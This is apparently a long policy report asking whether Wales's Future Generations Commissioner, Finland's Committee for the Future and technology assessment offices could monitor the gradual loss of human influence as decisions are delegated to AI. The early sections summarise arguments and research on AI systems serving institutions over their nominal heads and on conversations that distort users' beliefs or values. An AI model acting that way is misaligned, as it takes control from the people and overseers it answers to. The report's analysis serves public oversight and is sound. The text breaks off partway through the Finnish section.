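# Could future-generations commissioners and parliamentary technology assessment offices watch over the erosion of human agency by AI?

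## What is the erosion of human agency, and what would watching over it require?

The erosion of human agency by artificial intelligence (AI) is a slow decline in people's ability, individually and collectively, to steer their own lives and their economy, culture and state. It happens as people and organisations delegate to AI systems the tasks and decisions that humans used to handle. These delegations are ordinary acts, such as a firm letting software choose its suppliers or a ministry letting a language model draft its guidance. Few of them matter much alone, and the worry is about their combined effect.

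Researchers call the extreme outcome gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society's main systems without a sudden takeover by machines. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with abrupt events, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon or a system acting against its makers. Governments have some idea how to respond to an event, but a trend is harder to handle. It calls for an overseer, a public body that monitors the trend, reports on it and can hold decision-makers accountable for it. The overseer need not be a regulator. No country has given a public body this job, but several have institutions for other problems that develop slowly or span several policy areas, and one of those might be able to take it on.

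### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) put the argument in the form that later writers mostly discuss. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well on the whole. The first is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people. Employers need workers, armies need soldiers and ministries need clerks, so those in charge have a reason to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably willing. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

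AI could weaken both the influence people have through working and buying and the influence they have through deliberate action. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore produce most of the economy's output and, through what they buy, decide what it produces. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people can buy less. Deliberate action such as striking also loses force if employers no longer need the workers.

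Much the same holds for the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue or similar income and so have less need for their citizens' consent. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. State employees also act as a check on government, because officials apply rules with some judgment and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Replacing them with software would remove that check.

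The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep ideas circulating whether or not they benefit people.

Competition is the main reason people would allow this, even if nobody wants the overall result. A firm that keeps a person involved in every decision may lose business to a firm that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rival states.

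Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, for example by the state stepping in to protect workers, because the links between them can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profit on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income instead, people depend more on the state just when it depends less on them. In a milder outcome, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, but no longer control much. In the severe one, they cannot secure basic necessities and have lost the means to reverse course.

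### A benefits office hands over its work

A hypothetical office that decides disability claims shows the mechanism on a small scale, though its parts are real. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes AI and other algorithms in public benefits doing everything from entering data to deciding eligibility and allocating care. Ho, Martin and colleagues report that understaffed US state agencies are experimenting with AI in benefits work, and that one agency credits its system with learning all the state's eligibility rules and clearing a massive backlog in a month. British law already allows computers to be used in making social security decisions, as the legal magazine Counsel explains.

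The office begins with forty caseworkers and a six-month queue. It buys software that reads paper forms and fills in the records, a task nobody misses. Next the software summarises medical files. Then it recommends an award or a refusal, which a caseworker approves. The caseworkers nearly always agree with it, because it is usually right and a proper check takes an hour they don't have. The manager sees this, lets the software settle clear cases alone, and stops replacing caseworkers who retire. After a few years the software also screens appeals. The ministry uses the software's forecasts to draft the next year's rules, because the software holds the best data. Claimants now wait a day instead of six months, and errors have fallen.

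A caseworker who thinks a rule is cruel can no longer stretch it or complain to someone senior. A claimant can no longer find a person with the authority to reconsider the decision. The minister used to be able to hear from staff who had met the claimants, but now mostly consults the output of the system under review. Voters still choose the minister, but their choice has less effect on what happens at the counter. The manager could defend every step to any committee, and would probably be right each time.

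The caseworkers' habit of agreeing is realistic. Psychologists call it automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correction took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. A human signature may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it looks, and it may weaken further with time. This could affect many decisions, since US government agencies decide more cases a year than all the federal courts combined, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues,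 2026).

Courts can catch some of this. In Britain, an automated system that lacks human oversight may be an unlawful delegation of authority, and a claimant wrongly refused money has an obvious grievance. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban document plenty of such harm, including ruined credit and worsened health. But the loss of influence in the invented office would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

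Dependence on AI does not by itself amount to disempowerment either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. By that standard the benefits office is still recoverable, because the ministry could cancel the contract and hire caseworkers, provided enough people still knew how to do the job. An overseer would need to monitor the ability to reverse a delegation as closely as the delegation itself.

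### Would everyone lose, and would nobody resist?

A critic who broadly liked the paper raised a serious objection in the online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The critic argues that if engineers succeed in making AI systems do what their owners want, wages may vanish, but people will still own the capital, and AI can invest it for them. Presidents and company heads will have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to strike a deal with one another. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power in a small group, which is bad but different from everybody losing power. The critic guessed that universal disempowerment with well-behaved AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals. The essay adds that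 a slow problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better.

Jan Kulveit replied in a comment, *Also very rough response*. He expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution rather than its nominal head, and he doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from medieval customs collectors whose revenue the king could direct and spend, but today's king has almost no say over that revenue. Owning capital is no firm guarantee of power either, since property rights hold only while a state enforces them. Another commenter thought the royal example did not help Kulveit's case, because English kings gave up their powers after rebellion, execution and the threat of more, rather than losing them gradually and quietly.

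That exchange leaves open whether a small elite would keep control. That question matters less for the design of an overseer than the objection's point about timing, because most citizens lose influence either way. A society can respond to a slow problem as it emerges only if somebody is measuring it, so the point about timing supports having an overseer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises another objection, that scenarios of this kind count feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, and technologies have often changed course as a result. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into irrelevance without serious opposition, and major social conflict may well come first. This is a fair criticism of the paper's confidence in the trend, but it does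 not make the trend harmless. Public resistance is also likely to be better aimed where people have good information about who, or what, is deciding.

There is still little direct evidence of this erosion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. These findings concern individuals in single conversations, which is very different from human control of an economy. On society-wide effects, the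 *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them.

### Why nobody owns the problem

Public bodies usually take up a problem because something has gone wrong, someone has complained, or a firm they supervise has broken a rule. None of these happens in the benefits office. Claimants are mostly pleased with the faster service, the software supplier has delivered what it promised, and a data protection authority or an auditor who inspected the office might find everything in order. Complaints may be an especially poor guide here, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with greater potential to disempower them.

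Experts' views of responsibility show the same gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. It assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. A duty spread across such a broad category can easily end up with no particular office. Other dangerous industries connect those at risk with those responsible through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. Saeri and colleagues judge that such mechanisms are still emerging or absent for AI. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, the risk closest to the benefits office case, ranked eighth among the panel's top concerns but twentieth by severity.

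More rules like the current ones would not necessarily help. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) counts over 40 types of AI governance instrument in its *Preliminary Report*. The panel finds them fragmented, concentrated at company level and rarely designed to measure real-world effects.

Short-termism, the tendency of elected governments to favour benefits that arrive before the next election, makes all this worse. Keeping forty caseworkers costs money this year, while the loss from letting them go may show only after several ministers have moved on. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) centres on a related failing, in which visible crises take attention and staff away from slow structural risks, so institutions lose the capacity to deal with those risks and delegate more.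 In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible without them.

### Four candidates and five tests

Four kinds of institution look like possible overseers. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, an independent public officer whose job is to speak for the interests of people not yet born. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which studies long-term questions and usually does not handle bills. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely effects of technologies on society to inform public decisions. Many European parliaments have technology assessment offices that do similar work, linked through the European Parliamentary Technology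 Assessment (EPTA) network.

The commissioner and the committee are of interest because they look beyond the next election. The technology assessment bodies can follow one technology across the policy areas of many ministries, where the effects of delegation add up. None of the four was created to watch over human agency, so a similar purpose is only weak evidence that they could do it. This report compares them using five tests of its own, which do not come from any statute or outside study.

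The first requirement is a remit that allows the body to examine the matter. Gradual disempowerment happens across the economy, culture and the state together, so a body confined to one of them, or to public agencies alone, would miss the connections between them.

The test of information is whether the body can get data and expertise. It would need to know which decisions ministries and large firms have handed over to AI, and whether the people who nominally approve those decisions ever disagree. Companies hold much of the evidence. Sharma and McCain could study 1.5 million conversations because they worked at Anthropic, and outside researchers have little such access. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence, but someone would have to collect the data for them.

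Oversight needs to be fast because delegation to AI is spreading quickly. About 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A three-year inquiry into the invented benefits office might describe arrangements that the office had already abandoned.

An overseer would also need the power to force a reply. Soft powers let it advise, report, convene and recommend, while hard powers let it compel others by demanding documents or a formal answer, delaying a decision, or going to court. With soft powers alone, an overseer could publish a finding that claimants no longer have any route to a human decision, and the minister could ignore it. The power to require a public response by a fixed date is a modest hard power. The minister would still make the decision, but would have to give reasons that parliament,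 journalists and claimants could challenge.

The last test is whether the body is both independent and durable, since freedom to criticise the government is of limited use if the government can close the body the following year. This depends on who appoints the head, who sets the budget and who can abolish the office. Tracking a slow trend also requires comparable records over many years, kept by people whom ministers do not reassign whenever a more visible crisis arises.

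## How does Wales's Future Generations Commissioner work, and what has it changed?

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created the commissioner's post, and most of the job is getting other public bodies to follow the Act. The law takes a familiar definition of sustainability, meeting today's needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs, and applies it to the daily work of ministers, councils and health boards. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a ten-year review by members of the Welsh parliament, describes the Act as the first legislation of its kind in the world.

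### What the Act requires

Public bodies should work towards seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. As Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Senedd's research service, every body on a statutory list must set its own "well-being objectives", publish a statement of how they will serve the goals, act on them and report on progress each year. Each body must contribute as much as it can to all seven goals, including those far from its usual work.

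The Act also prescribes five "ways of working". A body must balance short-term against long-term needs, try to prevent problems or stop them getting worse, and consider how its objectives affect the Act's goals and the work of other bodies. It must also consider collaborating with others and involve people with an interest in the outcome. All five concern how a body reaches a decision, and none forbids a particular decision, such as a council closing a library or a health board buying software.

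The list has 55 members, including the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards, fire authorities, national parks and the national museum. Ministers added eight bodies in 2024. They leave out inspectorates, tribunals and advisory bodies because, in their view, these lack the right kind of strategic functions. Companies and charities have no duties under the Act, although witnesses told the committee that some, such as the Football Association of Wales and the Principality Building Society, had adopted its ideas anyway. The list also contains no UK government departments, so if one of them ran the imaginary benefits office of the previous section, the Act would cover neither the office nor its software supplier.

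Ministers must also measure progress. They have set 50 national indicators, with milestones for future years, and they publish the results annually in a report called *Well-being of Wales*. Within a year of each Senedd election, they must also publish a Future Trends Report on likely social, economic, environmental and cultural trends in Wales. The first two came out in 2017 and 2021.

Public bodies make less use of the indicators than they could, and they have no obligation to consider them when monitoring their own work. Derek Walker, the present commissioner, told the committee that bodies set objectives in such different ways that nobody could assess overall progress towards them. Ministers choose what to measure, so a commissioner who wanted an indicator of, say, how often people can still get a decision from a human being would have to persuade ministers to add it. Walker is now trying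 to do this with an indicator on food and diets.

### The commissioner and the Auditor General

Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Walker will serve until 2030. The commissioner acts as a guardian of future generations' interests, mostly by advising public bodies and encouraging them to think further ahead, and monitors how far those bodies are meeting their objectives. About a year before each Senedd election, the commissioner must publish a large review called the Future Generations Report.

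The same Act also requires the Auditor General for Wales, who audits public spending, to examine whether a body followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and chose steps to meet them. The commissioner looks at whether the body is meeting those objectives.

The two roles overlap, because examining the steps soon leads to examining the results. The two offices agreed how to handle this in a memorandum of understanding. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, told the committee that nobody starting from scratch would design the duties this way, and he asked for a single, broader and simpler duty.

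Marie Brousseau-Navarro, Walker's deputy, sorted Wales's several commissioners by strength for the committee. The Welsh Language Commissioner is a regulator who can set legal standards and check compliance. The Children's Commissioner champions a particular group, usually with a declaration of rights to rely on. The Future Generations Commissioner is a "promoter", closer to a coach than a judge, and Walker called this the weakest type.

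### A section 20 review, from opening to reply

The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how far a public body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner can require the body to supply relevant information, unless another law forbids disclosure, and must publish a report.

According to the government's explanatory notes on sections 20 to 22, a public body must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or chooses another course, in which case it must explain itself. Walker told the committee that public bodies must reply to his recommendations but don't have to carry them out. The two accounts are compatible because the body itself decides what counts as a good reason.

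Howe used this power on 31 January 2022 to open a review of the Welsh Government, focusing on internal processes such as training, impact assessments and lines of reporting. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, her office set terms of reference, examined the government's documents and held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and people from other organisations. Howe and the first minister had both committed to working collaboratively, so the government could start making changes before she finished the review.

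The summary of Howe's report that December, *A government fit for future generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2022), praised the enthusiasm she had found but also described its limits. About 70% of officials reported a high awareness of the five ways of working, but they varied in how well they could explain what they had done with them. In-depth training was voluntary and open only to some grades and professions. The government had created so many ways of checking that it was following the Act that Howe struggled to understand how they fitted together, and as far as she knew nobody had mapped them. Officials told her that successive crises left them little time for the long term, much the same failing that Sahoo puts at the centre of gradual disempowerment.

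Howe made a single recommendation, that the government publish a plan of improvements with dates and annual progress reports. She noted in the same document that the government was already planning to address every area she had listed. On 7 February 2023, a year and a week after the process opened, Hutt (2023), then minister for social justice, accepted the recommendation and published the plan. The Welsh Government later reported on progress with the plan's 51 actions.

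Recommendations can take years to produce results, as the case of training shows. Howe called for a mandatory element in her 2022 report, and Walker asked for mandatory training again in 2025. In March 2026 ministers accepted his recommendation, promised to include it in an updated plan, and added that mandatory training called for "a delicate balance" with the pressure to deliver services.

Howe's earlier review had been more confrontational. She started it in March 2020, paused it until October while public bodies dealt with Covid-19, and published it in February 2021. It covered nine bodies that together spent £6.3 billion a year on buildings, goods and services. In her press release *Wales' £6bn of public funds not being spent in the interest of future generations* (2021), she accused the government of failing to show clear leadership on procurement. She added that for most of the money,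 "we simply have no idea of the outcomes".

The Welsh Government gave a reasoned answer to each of Howe's 13 recommendations. It accepted four outright, accepted six in part or with an exception, and offered an alternative to the other three. For instance, Howe wanted a centre of excellence to help public bodies buy well, and the government offered a "discovery exercise" to test whether such a centre was the right solution. She also wanted the new programme for government to include commitments on procurement. Ministers refused because they regarded that document as the exclusive business of an elected government.

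The committee's March 2026 report records only these two section 20 reviews, both held by Howe. Walker had been in office for three years by then. Howe told the committee that threatening a review had sometimes been enough to produce action, and a count of reviews would show little of that effect.

The government says both reviews led to change. In a written reply that the Senedd (2026) published in March, the responsible minister said the 2022 review led directly to the improvement plan. She also described the commissioner's work as a leading factor in the creation of a legal duty of socially responsible procurement in 2023. The first claim is easy to believe, but the second needs some care, because the government's reply to the procurement review already referred to a draft bill containing such a duty and used it as a reason for declining some of Howe's recommendations. Her review may still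 have strengthened the bill. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, was more critical and told the committee it was unclear whether section 20 reviews had led to any change.

The part of this procedure useful for overseeing delegation to AI is the exchange of documents. A commissioner can examine a ministry, ask for its papers and publish a finding, and ministers must then answer in writing. But the commissioner's power to obtain information covers only the listed public bodies, so a software company could decline to explain its product.

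### What the commissioner cannot do

The commissioner cannot veto or delay a decision, fine anyone or order a public body to change course. The Act also does not empower the commissioner to take a public body to court, and the committee has asked the government to consider adding that power.

Citizens also have little power to enforce the Act. Jane Hutt, by then Cabinet Secretary for Social Justice, told the committee that ministers had chosen not to give people enforceable rights under it because its purpose was to promote better decisions. Witnesses knew of no successful legal challenge based on the Act. The charity network Food Sense Wales pointed to failed attempts to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets.

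Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, thought the courts might have more to enforce than people assume. A judge could ask whether a body took the five ways of working into account, as judges already do with similar duties in environmental law. But these duties are procedural. A claimant could win by showing that the body had skipped a step, and the body might then take that step and reach the same decision.

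### The motorway that Wales did not build

Supporters of the Act often cite the cancellation of the M4 relief road. The Welsh Government wanted to build 23 kilometres of new motorway south of Newport to relieve congestion on the existing M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with several protected wildlife sites. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road on 4 June 2019. Howe had opposed it for three years, but that alone does not show that she stopped it.

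Howe wrote to the responsible minister in June 2016 with her concerns about the M4 relief road. In her *Proof of evidence* to the public inquiry, which opened in February 2017, she said the road was not in the best interests of future generations and questioned the need for it, its social and environmental effects, and its business case. BBC News reported in *M4 relief road* that she considered the plan "ill-conceived".

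That September she went further and accused ministers of misinterpreting their own Act (BBC News, *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*). In its closing submission to the inquiry, the government called her suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). The inspector who ran the inquiry then recommended building the road.

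Drakeford gave two grounds for overruling him in his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019). First, the cabinet had reviewed its whole capital budget on 29 April 2019 and concluded that it could not accept the cost, which BBC News (2019) put at £1.4 billion. Without funding, there was no prospect of building the road in the foreseeable future, so forcing people to sell their land was not justified. Second, Drakeford would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector had to the damage to the Gwent Levels, their wildlife and their historic landscape, and judged that it outweighed the benefits.

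The first ground, which came from a discussion of affordability, was enough by itself. Drakeford noted that the cabinet had not disputed the inspector's view that the road was sound value for money. On the second ground, his position was close to Howe's, but many other people had made the same case. In slides on the inquiry titled *'You can't legislate for a culture change'*, Smyth counts 47 parties besides the government that gave evidence, including both supporters and objectors. Friends of the Earth had fought an earlier version of the plans in court and lost, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019).

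Drakeford's letter did list the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires ministers to set, among the things he had considered. Howe called the decision brave. She was also pleased that the government had considered the needs of future generations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). But the government had not adopted her reading of the law. Two weeks later, she was arranging to meet officials about their differences over how to interpret it, which *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) described as fundamental.

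The government would probably have cancelled the road without her because of its cost. She gave opponents an official ally who could publicly tell the government that it was breaking the spirit of its own law. This has some value, and a commissioner could do the same when a ministry plans to hand decisions to an AI system. But the M4 project was unusually well suited to that kind of pressure because it had a mapped route, a price, a decision date and an 83-day public inquiry. The manager of the benefits office never faces a similar deadline or inquiry, because he hands over his caseworkers' decisions a few at a time.

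### A small budget and an accounting rule

Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee in June 2025 that the commissioner's office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. Howe had complained in her 2022 review that limited resources restricted how much the office could support change on the scale the Act called for.

The shortage affects reviews most. A section 20 review costs extra money, which the office used to set aside in reserves. Walker told the committee that he can no longer hold reserves because accounting rules have changed. He would therefore have to pay for a review from one year's budget or ask ministers for more money, when he might well be reviewing their own government. The Auditor General does not depend on the government for funds in this way.

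The committee called the situation unacceptable and asked the government to resolve it before the Senedd dissolved in April 2026. It also warned more broadly that ministerial control of the budget could make a commissioner less independent and less candid. No one on the committee claimed that ministers had cut the budget to silence a critic. Ministers would have little need to do so, because the rules already make the commissioner's strongest power difficult to afford.

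### Ten years on

*Fit for the Future?* is the fullest assessment of the Act so far. The committee had six members from four parties, and its chair was from Labour, the party whose government had introduced the Act and still administered it. Between May and December 2025 the committee collected 59 written submissions and questioned academics, public bodies, both commissioners, the Auditor General and the responsible minister. Nearly 350 members of the public also took part in its engagement programme, including children and young people in focus groups.

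Most witnesses liked the Act but thought public bodies were putting it into practice too slowly. Walker said Wales was not on track to reach the seven goals. Some witnesses blamed Covid-19, Brexit and the rising cost of living, which had repeatedly diverted attention to immediate problems. Others said some bodies met the Act's requirements on paper through a separate process while running their operations as before. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's vocabulary but still work against its aims.

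The committee was most worried about prevention. Health and care bodies know that preventing an illness is usually better than treating it, but they have annual budgets and patients who need treatment now. The Welsh Sports Association complained that public bodies under short-term financial pressure cut services with long-term benefits because the law does not require them to provide those services.

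Few people outside government know that the Act exists. In a survey of the commissioner's own stakeholders, nearly 80% said they understood it fairly well or better, but the members of the public who met the committee generally did not know about it. Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, contrasted the interest it attracts abroad with the "many, many, many people in Wales" who have never heard of it. The members of the public tended to approve of the Act once they learned what it was for. They judged it by whether anyone listened to them, and many felt that nobody did. One said that the council paid attention only to minor matters "like picking benches for a park". Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University reported evidence that the Act had led public bodies to change little or nothing about how they involve people.

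This finding bears directly on human agency because involvement is the only part of the Act specifically about people's influence over decisions. Participants found it the weakest part, although the duty has existed for ten years and has an independent officer to promote it.

Several witnesses, including the Welsh Local Government Association, blamed such disappointments on the Act's "lack of teeth". The association argued that the Act offers no obvious way to test whether a decision advances the goals and no consequence if it doesn't. The Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that penalties would turn a cooperative effort into an exercise in compliance. Howe, Davidson and Crompton also favoured persuasion over stronger enforcement, although Howe wanted a way to get help from the courts when a body failed to comply with a review. The committee found opinion fairly evenly divided but decided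 that accountability needed strengthening, because public trust may suffer if a law promises a great deal but compels little.

The committee reported general agreement that the commissioner gives good value for money. The office now repeats this in its publicity, but the evidence is thin, consisting largely of favourable comments from organisations that work with the commissioner. The Auditor General had not assessed the Act's value for money and thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to do so. The Institute of Welsh Affairs wanted somebody to check how the office spends its money and what the spending achieves. At £1.6 million a year, the office would not need to achieve much to be worth its cost. This is a reasonable argument for keeping it but does not show that it works.

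Crompton's ten-year report, *No Time to Lose*, which the committee quotes, came out in April 2025. He found that the Act was changing conversations, influencing longer-term planning and affecting some day-to-day decisions, but was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and he said the health system in particular had some way to go. This is probably the fairest short assessment available, because Crompton was an auditor with no stake in the commissioner's success.

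### Fifty recommendations and the replies

The commissioner published his Future Generations Report in the same month, with 50 recommendations on subjects from school meals to river pollution. Public bodies under the Act have a duty to answer the recommendations. *Cymru Can*, the commissioner's briefing for the new government, reports that 50 of these bodies, or 89%, had replied by July 2026. They had adopted 22% of the recommendations, accepted 30%, and accepted many more "in principle".

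Walker's office also reports some practical results. All 13 of the local boards that bring together councils, health boards and other services are now assessing climate risks, up from only half before. Thirty-two bodies have promised to map how much they spend on prevention, and his team has been working with five of them on this.

The percentages mean less than they appear to, because the Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026), its table of replies from March 2026, often uses "adopted" for things the government was already doing. *Annex 1* marks as adopted a recommendation to become a "Marmot nation", which means following a set of principles for reducing health inequality, but the health secretary had announced that commitment the month before Walker's report appeared. It also counts a recommendation to involve the public more as adopted, based on a law from 2021.

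Ministers answered other recommendations without agreeing to them. They described several as "considering positively for the future" and left others to the next government. They declared two "not applicable", one for a headline target on restoring nature and one for a commission on AI. They rejected Walker's proposal to ring-fence money for prevention, arguing that institutions should control their own budgets and that prevention should be part of all spending. The committee did not accept that argument and asked the next government to reconsider.

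Even so, the table is useful because anyone who cares about one of these subjects can see what the commissioner asked for and how ministers replied, and can quote that reply to them a few years later.

### After the election of May 2026

The election brought in a new government led by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. The party's manifesto promised to review the Act and to work with the commissioner so that it "delivers meaningful, measurable change". Hutt's officials had spent the previous year preparing an evaluation of the Act, but they could not commit their successors to carrying it out.

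The committee had asked for a rapid review, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the next election in 2030. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations Discussion Paper* (2026) records that Walker welcomed the committee's report. He also asked the new ministers to give their own replies to his 50 recommendations by 1 November 2026, replacing their predecessors' replies, around the time the Act required them to publish new well-being objectives. His next full report is due in 2029.

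## How does Finland's Committee for the Future work, and does parliament listen to it?

Wales appointed an outsider to remind public bodies to consider the long term, while Finland gave a similar job to the Committee for the Future, made up of 17 members of its own parliament. It is one of 16 standing committees, and its counterpart in the government is the prime minister. It began work in 1993 and was the first committee of its kind in the world, so it has the longest record of what happens when elected politicians study the future themselves.

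### Two professors and a recession

The idea came from members of parliament rather than ministers. Martti Tiuri of the National Coalition and Eero Paloheimo of the Greens both had academic backgrounds at Helsinki University of Technology. Tiuri complained that members were too rushed to keep up with science, and Paloheimo said he had entered parliament mainly to curb its short-termism. Paloheimo wrote a motion to amend the constitution so that every government would have to report on long-term challenges. Of the 200 members, 167 signed it, a record for a private member's motion.

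The political scientists Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, link this support to the upheaval of the early 1990s. Events had caught Finland unprepared, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc had helped push it into a severe recession. Even so, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee advised members to reject the motion. Members passed it in a weaker form, as a resolution instead of a constitutional clause. The government produced its first Report on the Future in 1993, and parliament set up a temporary committee to answer it.

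*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023), a later study by the same two scholars, reports that Tiuri and Paloheimo had tactical reasons for building their plan around a government report. Such a report cannot lead to a vote of confidence, and answering it takes no work away from other committees.

Opposition continued through the 1990s. Some members thought the existing committees could consider the future themselves, and others objected to a permanent committee with no laws or budgets to work on. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against making it permanent. The full parliament overruled that advice by 96 votes to 73, and the committee has been permanent since 2000.

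### One report in each term

The government must submit a Report on the Future once every four-year term. The prime minister and cabinet choose the theme, which has included the ageing population, a carbon-neutral Finland and, in 2017 and 2018, the future of work. The report usually arrives about halfway through the term. By then the committee has often learned the theme from the Prime Minister's Office and started its own research. It hears from dozens of experts, with more academics and fewer interest groups than other committees hear from, and drafts a reply about as long as the report. If members find the government's theme too narrow, they widen it.

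The committee acts mainly through the resolutions it writes into this reply. Once the full parliament approves them, they become general instructions to the government, which has to explain in its annual reports how it has responded. A resolution stays in force across elections until the committee drops it, so a new government inherits the instructions given to the previous one. In Wales, by contrast, the commissioner had to ask new ministers in 2026 for new replies to his recommendations.

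In practice, the resolutions are often so general that responsibility falls on several ministries, and a 2007 evaluation by the Prime Minister's Office found that carrying them out and monitoring them had caused problems. The reply also tends to reach the full parliament at the end of the term, when members have more urgent business and little time to debate it. Nobody would learn from a resolution asking ministers to "consider the effects of automation" whether a benefits claimant can still reach a human decision-maker. The resolution would have to be much narrower than usual.

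The committee chooses the rest of its work itself. Its official page, Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, describes these "own projects" as its most important efforts. Each new committee typically spends more than six months hearing experts and deliberating before it settles on an agenda. Between 2000 and 2018, the committee produced 76 publications on subjects from nanotechnology to municipal democracy, and more than a third of them were over 100 pages long.

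### A committee without bills

Party groups appoint the committee's 17 members in proportion to their seats in parliament. The committee has four staff, which is normal for a Finnish committee but fewer than many technology assessment offices have, and a research budget of about €70,000 a year. According to the 2013 Finnish entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, it is not among the most sought-after committees after an election.

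Because the committee handles no bills, its members have little reason to follow a party line. Koskimaa and Raunio compare its meetings to an academic seminar, and one of their interviewees called its slow pace "an antithesis to Twitter politics". The committee can also take up subjects that span several ministries, such as delegation to AI, without waiting for a minister to propose a law.

The drawback is that the committee is not involved in most of parliament's work. Other committees can ask it for statements on matters they are handling, but it has tended to regard such requests as a distraction. Of the 82 statements it issued between 2000 and 2018, only one concerned legislation, and the rest dealt with budgets and government reports. It averaged about four statements a year, while Finnish committees in general averaged nearly 20 from 2009 to 2017. A new general secretary raised the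 number to seven a year from 2016 to try to bring the committee closer to parliament's everyday work.

### Scoring a hundred technologies

The committee also assesses technology for parliament, and EPTA's *Full Members* lists Finland as one of the network's 14 full members. Since 2012 the committee has commissioned a series of reports on "radical technologies", which try to anticipate how new inventions will change society over the next 20 years. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) describe the method in detail in *Radical Technology Inquirer*. They write as insiders, since two of the four designed the method, another was the committee's senior adviser, and the fourth was a member of parliament who had chaired the subcommittee behind it.

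For the 2018 edition, up to 2,600 people in an online group shared news articles about scientific and technical advances. Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi selected 1,600 of the articles and sorted them into 100 technologies, such as self-driving vehicles and speech recognition. They also divided society into 20 areas, including health care, passenger transport, and work and income. For each area, they described the current dominant arrangement and a challenger that new technology might make possible. In passenger transport, for example, self-driving vehicles used as a service might displace private cars with human drivers.

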